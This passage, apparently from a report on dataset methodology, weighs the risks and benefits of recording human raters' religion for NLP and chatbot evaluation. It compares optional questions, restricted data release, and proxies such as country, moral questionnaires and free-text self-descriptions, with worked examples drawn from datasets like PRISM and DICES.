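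False answers distort results most for small groups. If 1% of PRISM's non-Muslim participants had claimed to be Muslim, they would make up about 15 of the 31 people in the Muslim group, while 15 false answers among the 487 Christians would hardly matter. Raters would also have a reason to lie if a study paid only members of one religion. Saakyan and colleagues mention a similar problem with people who have more than one nationality, who may report whichever brings the highest pay.

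Even accurate information about a rater can make a language model's predictions worse. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* states in its subtitle that giving a model more attributes can hurt its agreement with human raters.

### How to collect religion more safely

Researchers can reduce each of these risks and still ask about religion. The simplest way is to make the answer optional. DICES included "Prefer not to answer" on every question, and workers who skipped the survey in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* received the same pay as those who completed it. POPQUORN's raters saw an explanation of why the researchers wanted the information, and over 95% of those in the offensiveness task filled in the questionnaire. Huang and colleagues found that clear purposes and a good reputation can ease workers' concerns.

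A high response rate doesn't prove that the answers are honest, and letting raters skip the question about religion can distort the sample. If atheists in a religious country are the most likely to skip it, the remaining data will make the country look more religiously uniform than it is. That distortion is worth accepting, because requiring an answer would put pressure on the people whom an honest answer could hurt most.

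Researchers can also publish less than they collect. The British Muslim woman in the earlier calculation would be the only match for her country, age, gender and religion. If the public file recorded only whether a person had named a religion, she would be one of about 19 matches. Other researchers could apply to use the detailed answers in a secure system, or send their analysis to the dataset's owners and receive only the results. The owners would have to withhold results for very small groups. Publishing less detail about religion also offers little protection if the same file includes a conversation in which she discusses her faith.

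Leaving out the question also hides who is missing from the rater pool. Nobody would know that no ToxiREX rater named Christianity if the raters hadn't been asked. Leaving it out also doesn't fully protect raters' privacy. *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021) points out that workers reveal sensitive information through their labels, especially in subjective tasks. Someone who marks every insult to Sikhs as extreme and barely reacts to other insults has given a strong hint about their own religion.

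The arguments for leaving religion out are much stronger for some projects than for others. Publishing each rater's religion would be reckless if there were only three raters, or if they lived in a country where the answer could lead to arrest. But these arguments don't justify omitting an optional question about religion and a table of totals from a survey of 1,000 people in countries with religious freedom.

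### Country, moral values and other substitutes

Some researchers don't record religion and instead use information that may be correlated with it. Country is the most convenient, because platforms and vendors already record it. Parrish and colleagues matched raters to prompts by country and language, which helps with questions about local law. But country doesn't identify religious minorities, the people an analyst most needs to find. In a country that is 80% Christian and 10% Muslim, treating everyone as Christian would be right for 80% of people but would misclassify every Muslim. Cultural zones have the same problem on a larger scale.

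Combining religion with migration in one field creates a different problem. According to *You Are What You Annotate* (2023), the hate speech dataset HS-Brexit records whether each rater is a Muslim immigrant. The people recorded as "no" could include a Muslim born in Leeds and a Catholic who moved there from Poland. If Muslim immigrants rate a post differently, the field can't show whether the difference comes from their religion, their experience of migration or both.

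Moral questionnaires measure more directly the convictions that might influence a rating. In *That is Unacceptable* (2025), 57 students, activists and researchers judged YouTube comments about controversies involving celebrities. The study examined whether raters' moral profiles were related to characteristics such as gender, age, nationality and education, but did not list religion. Saakyan and colleagues cite evidence that moral values predict safety ratings better than broad demographic groups do, but consider them costly to collect and difficult to scale. Thirty questions at ten seconds each would take five minutes per person. At PRISM's rate of pay, surveying 1,500 people would cost about £1,100, or 8% of what PRISM paid its participants.

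A moral questionnaire may be better for predicting ratings, but it can't replace data on religion for checking whether a chatbot serves believers as well as it serves non-believers. A Muslim and a Christian could have identical scores for loyalty and purity but react very differently to a joke about Muhammad. A moral questionnaire may also collect sensitive data. In the widely used 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire, respondents rate how relevant God's approval of a person's actions is to their moral judgements.

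Free-text descriptions like PRISM's let raters decide what is important about themselves, but believers may leave out their religion. If 30% of PRISM's 590 religious participants wrote about their faith, and nobody without a religion did, the other 413 would be grouped with the 851 participants who have no affiliation and would make up a third of that group. A 10-point difference between religious and non-religious participants would then appear as 6.7 points. A few sentences in a rater's own words can also make them easier to identify than a ticked box would.

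Two other methods avoid asking about identity. *When the Majority is Wrong* found that questions about people's online preferences were very useful for predicting their ratings and less invasive than extensive demographic questions. *You Are What You Annotate* learns from each rater's past labels, which requires an anonymous identifier but no personal details. Either method could help a developer predict what a religious rater will find offensive, but the developer couldn't check whether those predictions are less accurate for religious raters than for everyone else without knowing which raters are religious.
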